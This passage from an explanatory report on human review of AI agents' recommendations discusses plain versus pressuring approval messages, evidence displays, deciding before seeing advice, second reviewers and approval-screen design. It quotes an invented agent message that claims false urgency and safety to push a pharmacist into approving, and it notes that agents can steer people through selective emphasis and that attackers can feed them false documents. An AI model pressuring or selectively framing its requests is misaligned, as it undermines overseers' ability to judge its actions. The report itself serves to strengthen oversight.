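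Article 4, on AI literacy, applies more widely. As adopted in 2024, it required providers and deployers (the organisations that use AI systems) to do what they could to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Companies should check the amended text before relying on that wording. They should also be careful about treating a completed course as evidence of good oversight, since the doctors who had studied AI for 20 hours still did worse when some of its advice was wrong.

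## Plain agent messages and checks outside the conversation

Training and reminders work only if the reviewer stays alert. An organisation can rely less on that alertness by changing what the agent's message contains, or by adding a check that doesn't depend on the agent's account. A plain message makes the agent's claims easier to check, but only a separate record or another person can show that the agent started from a false document. Researchers have tested some ways of showing evidence and of making people decide before they see the agent's answer. Most of the other measures are recommendations published without test results.

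### A medication change written two ways

In this invented case, a hospital pharmacy receives a liquid medicine that is twice as strong as its old stock. The hospital's prescribing system tells nurses how many millilitres to give, so it needs to know the strength. An agent prepares the change and asks a pharmacist to approve it:

> I have triple-checked this update to the medication system and it is completely safe. Every minute of delay puts patients in danger. Please approve it now.

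A plainer message would give the pharmacist something to check:

> Action: change the medicine's strength in the prescribing system from 10 mg/ml to 20 mg/ml, on all wards.
>
> Effects: for a 100 mg dose, the system will show nurses a volume of 5 ml instead of 10 ml. You can reverse the setting, but not doses that nurses have already given.
>
> Evidence: the delivery note and a photograph of the new label both show 20 mg/ml (both attached). Twelve test prescriptions produced the right volume (log attached).
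>
> Not checked: whether any ward still has old bottles. A patient given 5 ml from an old bottle would get half the dose.
>
> Alternative: keep the new bottles in the pharmacy and leave the setting at 10 mg/ml. The stock record shows enough old bottles to last until Thursday.
>
> Deadline: 18:00 today, when the new bottles are scheduled to go to the wards. Until then, waiting does not affect any dose.

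The pharmacist can't verify "triple-checked", because it doesn't identify what the agent checked. If a delivery note is wrong, reading it three times is no better than reading it once. The second version replaces the phrase with two documents and a log that the pharmacist can open. It also drops "completely safe", which is for the pharmacist to judge.

The effects and the unchecked item show that acting too early is also dangerous. If the new bottles arrive before the change, nurses will give 10 ml and patients will get 200 mg, twice the intended dose. If the change comes while a ward is still using old bottles, patients will get 50 mg, half the intended dose. The first message mentioned only the danger of delay, so a pharmacist who trusted it would have had no reason to phone the wards.

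The first message also presented only two options, approving or endangering patients. The alternative shows that the pharmacy can wait two or three days with little downside. The deadline shows that "every minute" was false, since no patient is affected before 18:00.

The experiments on wording did not test this format. In one of them, neutral explanations raised reliance, so any benefit would have to come from the added content and not the calmer tone. The plain message is also several times longer, and the facts in it can persuade. A pharmacist might find six tidy headings reassuring and approve without phoning anyone. The hospital could reduce that risk by putting the unchecked item first, or by requiring an answer to it before the approval button works. The headings also don't ensure that the contents are complete or true, because an agent can list only the gaps it has identified, and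 an attacker who controls it can put false information under every heading.

### Urgent and one-sided messages

In a real emergency, a message that doesn't convey urgency could lead to deaths. An agent can convey urgency plainly by giving a time limit and its source. Suppose the new bottles have reached one ward early. The agent could write that Ward 6 scanned in a new bottle at 14:10 and that the next dose is due at 14:30. This is more alarming than "every minute of delay", and the pharmacist can confirm it by phoning the ward.

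The objection is stronger when the pharmacist has forty requests waiting and may not open this one in time. The approval system could then sort requests by deadline or sound an alert, if it takes the deadline from the schedule and not from the agent's wording. If there are only seconds to act, reading any message takes too long, and the hospital would do better to authorise a safe action in advance, such as blocking the medicine until somebody has looked at the problem.

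A harder objection is that a neutrally worded message can still steer the reader by what it includes and in what order, as the coding agent's honest but one-sided arguments did. The plain message above has the same weakness. It covers the change under five headings and the alternative in two sentences, which makes the change look like the serious option.

Giving each option equal length would help. The agent would describe keeping the new bottles in the pharmacy as fully as the change, covering the effects, the evidence and what it had not checked for each. The pharmacist might then notice that the Thursday estimate depends on a stock record nobody has counted against the shelves. The paper on the analysts' trial proposes a similar measure but does not test it.

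Equal length doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the agent still chooses the alternatives and could pair its preferred action with a weak one. When one option really is much better, equal space could also make a bad option look reasonable. Equal space works better for choices between defensible options, such as how to define an inactive customer, than for the invoice case, where the question is whether one number is genuine.

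### What developers tell their models

Developers already publish rules against much of this. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks them to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It allows appeals to emotion that are "accurate and relevant", which would include the bottle on Ward 6 but not the invented danger. Its rules also cover far more than tone, since they forbid creating false impressions through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis" and similar methods.

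The same document distinguishes a strong duty not to deceive from a weak duty to volunteer information, which other considerations can outweigh. The strong duty should apply if the agent mentions its twelve successful tests but not that it left the old bottles unchecked, because this omission is likely to give the pharmacist a false impression of safety.

OpenAI's rules have a similar aim. In its February 2025 post *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to not letting its models be used for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should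 handle false or unsupported premises. Both changes could matter for approvals, since an altered invoice is a false premise, but a model can't apply the rule unless it first identifies the premise as doubtful.

Neither company claims that its models comply perfectly. OpenAI described its Spec in March 2026 as partly a target for future behaviour, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the document.

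Measurements of compliance predate the current rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's then-current constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules, with lower scores on some important points, including avoiding political manipulation. The two averages aren't comparable, because the rulebooks differ and the main scores came from each developer's own model acting as judge. Both models are now well behind the current ones. The audit gives reason to doubt that publishing a rule ensures a model will follow it, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how often its agent will exaggerate a deadline.

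A company's own instructions can matter as much as the developer's rules. Anthropic's constitution encourages balanced perspectives "where relevant", yet the Claude agent in the analysts' trial argued for one side because the researchers had instructed it to. The trial suggests that an organisation that asks its agent to present both sides should read a sample of real messages to check that the agent does so, although the trial was not a test of compliance.

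### Evidence beside the recommendation

Even a plain message is still the agent's account, and showing the underlying documents lets the reviewer compare it with its source. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use such documents when an AI checks facts. The researchers recruited 208 people online and gave each of them eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage, and half of its verdicts were wrong.

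Participants had five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They could open two short evidence documents on the same screen. One group saw only the verdict and the percentage. A second group also read reasons for the verdict, and a third also read reasons for the AI's certainty or uncertainty, such as a conflict between the two documents.

| Explanation | Used the verdict when right | Used the verdict when wrong | Opened all the evidence |
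|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations made no detectable difference to how often people used the AI's verdict (*p* = 0.164). Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the experiment and adds a separate test for wrong verdicts, which also found no significant difference (*p* = 0.307). The measure of discrimination used earlier, *d′*, was about 1.0 in all three groups. Overall, people used a right verdict or declined a wrong one roughly 69% of the time.

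The explanations did lead people to read less. A little over half of those who had an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those who didn't. Those who read less did about as well, perhaps because the explanations quoted the relevant passages. But reading less would be dangerous with an agent that quotes selectively, and Warren and colleagues warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive.

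Every group had the evidence, so these results don't show that displaying it reduces overreliance. Sun reports that participants agreed with the AI 50% of the time when they used the evidence and 64% when they didn't. But they chose when to use it, and may have done so mainly when they already doubted the verdict. The figures also combine right and wrong verdicts, so lower agreement could mean better judgment or just more suspicion.

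Warren and colleagues suggest that evidence stops explanations from causing overreliance. That may be right, but participants in the earlier experiment could also see the facts of each case, and neutral explanations still raised their reliance. The type of explanation may matter too, since the fact-checking explanations pointed to particular passages that a reader could compare with the documents.

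A team that has the supplier's record should probably put it on the approval screen instead of linking to it. Almost everyone in this experiment opened at least one document. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to outside pages between about 7% and 28% of the time. The evidence is limited because the tasks differed, and a paid participant with eight claims to judge has more patience than a busy manager.

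The evidence shown to users also has to be chosen carefully. The researchers told participants to assume that the documents were reasonably reliable and removed the names of the sources to prevent bias. Some participants then treated statistics as a sign of credibility. In the invoice case, the agent's evidence would be the altered invoice, and a manager who opened it would find the same account number the agent had reported. A useful display would show that number next to the one on file, along with the date the file last changed, and would take the number on file and the date from a system the agent can't edit.

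### Deciding before seeing the advice

While preparing their experiment, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. In three trial sessions, people often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study how people judge AI advice, so they changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict. Three sessions are thin evidence, but they suggest that the question people are asked affects what they look at. An organisation that wants independent judgment could ask about the facts before it asks about the recommendation.

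In a stricter version of this idea, which designers call cognitive forcing, the person makes a decision about the case before seeing the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such measures in 2021 and concluded that they can reduce overreliance on AI. The usual explanation is that people who decide first have to work through the case and can then compare the advice with their own answer, whereas people who see the advice first judge whether it sounds reasonable.

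Later results suggest that deciding first is not enough. Participants in the LSAT experiment answered first and still often followed wrong advice, and most of the analysts who stated a view early switched when the agent opposed it. Neither experiment randomly assigned whether people decided before or after seeing the advice, so neither measures how much deciding first helps.

Deciding first should help most when the person has information the agent lacks. If the finance manager is asked whether a payment seems genuine, they will guess, which gives little protection. Entering the supplier's account number from the company's own records before seeing the agent's number would reveal that the two don't match.

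If the lookup takes 30 seconds and the manager handles 200 payments a day, it adds 100 minutes to the day's work. The company could let software compare the numbers for established suppliers and reserve the manual step for new or changed accounts. Otherwise, managers will probably start copying the number from the invoice, which would make the check useless.

In a related proposal, evaluative AI, the system gives evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one, and the person chooses. Warren and colleagues describe it as mainly theoretical so far. It would also slow routine approvals, where people use the agent mainly for its recommendation.

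### Checks that don't use the agent's account

Ordinary software could write the plain risk summary on the OWASP list, so that the agent doesn't describe its own action. For a payment, the summary could show that the account number differs from the one on file, that the company has never paid this account, and that the bank can't recall the transfer after a certain hour. The summary would be the same however persuasive the agent's message was. But it would cover only what somebody programmed the software to compare. The hospital's summary, for example, would leave out old bottles on a ward unless the software had access to stock levels.

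A check outside the chat, such as a phone call to the supplier, can catch errors that no internal record reveals. The call works only if the manager takes the phone number from the company's own file, since an attacker who changed the account number on the invoice could have changed the phone number too. More generally, an outside check isn't independent if one false document could corrupt both the agent's output and the result of the check.

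Many proposed AI reviewers would fail that test. Walsh reports a recommendation to run "judge agents" alongside the main system to criticise its output and raise counterarguments, but gives no results for them. The closest evidence is the trial in which doctors did better with other models' accuracy ratings and a benchmark figure. In the invoice case, a judge agent would need the supplier's file as well as the invoice and the first agent's reasoning.

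In *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, Zeltser notes that organisations already require two people to approve wire transfers and recommends the same for AI-recommended actions with comparable consequences. The reviewer in the earlier invented example approved 95% of right recommendations and 60% of wrong ones. If two such reviewers decided independently and both had to approve, 36 of the 100 wrong recommendations would pass (0.6 × 0.6), while wrongful refusals would rise from 45 to about 88. If approving a wrong recommendation is 50 times as harmful as refusing a right one, total harm would fall from 3,045 to about 1,888.

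But two people who read the same message don't decide independently. If the agent's reasons convince both of them in the same cases, all 60 wrong recommendations still pass, despite the expense of a second review. Asking the first reviewer for reasons won't help much, since most of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments as their own. The second reviewer should therefore start with the proposed action and the company's records, and see the agent's message only after reaching a view.

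The layout of the approval screen can also push people towards one choice. *Disclosure and Mitigation of AI Influence on Operator Decisions* (jorgeraad, 2026) covers AI platforms that run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses in a system. Its author, a software engineer at a company that builds penetration-testing agents, recommends that high-impact approvals have no preselected answer and show the options to refuse and approve with equal prominence. The options could also appear in random order, and the most severe actions could require typed confirmation. OWASP added this to its standard for such platforms in May 2026 as optional advice. The proposal cites established findings on default choices but reports no test of these measures on people who supervise agents.

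Removing a default would stop a manager from approving a false account number by pressing Enter, though it wouldn't reveal that the number was false. jorgeraad also recommends logging whether the person actively chose an answer or clicked through a default, which model and prompt shaped the screen, and which options the system filtered out before the person saw them. An auditor could then check whether a manager who approved a payment had been shown an option to refuse it.

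These measures catch different errors. The table compares them on two of the earlier invented cases, the altered invoice and the deletion of 40,000 customer accounts under a loose definition of "inactive". "Recommended" means that a measure was proposed but not itself tested.

| Measure | Status | Altered invoice | Definition of "inactive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives at equal length | Recommended | Unlikely to help | Helps if the agent includes the other definition |
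| Evidence on the screen | Tested, but not against a screen without evidence | Helps if it includes the number on file | Helps if it shows both counts |
| Deciding first | Tested | Helps if the manager looks up the number | Helps if the manager defines the term first |
| Risk summary from software | Recommended | Helps if it compares the number with the file | Helps only if somebody programmed both definitions |
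| Verification outside the chat | Recommended | A call to the supplier exposes the change | Helps if the manager asks the staff who know the customers |
| Judge agent | Recommended; related ratings tested with doctors | Helps if it has the supplier's file | May raise the other definition |
| Second reviewer | Recommended | Helps if the reviewer uses the file | Helps if the reviewer asks how the agent built the list |
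| No preselected choice | Recommended | Prevents careless approval only | Prevents careless approval only |

The invoice needs to be checked against a trusted record, which software can do at the moment of payment. A manager would have more control over the deletion by defining "inactive" before the agent builds the list, when changing the definition takes almost no work.
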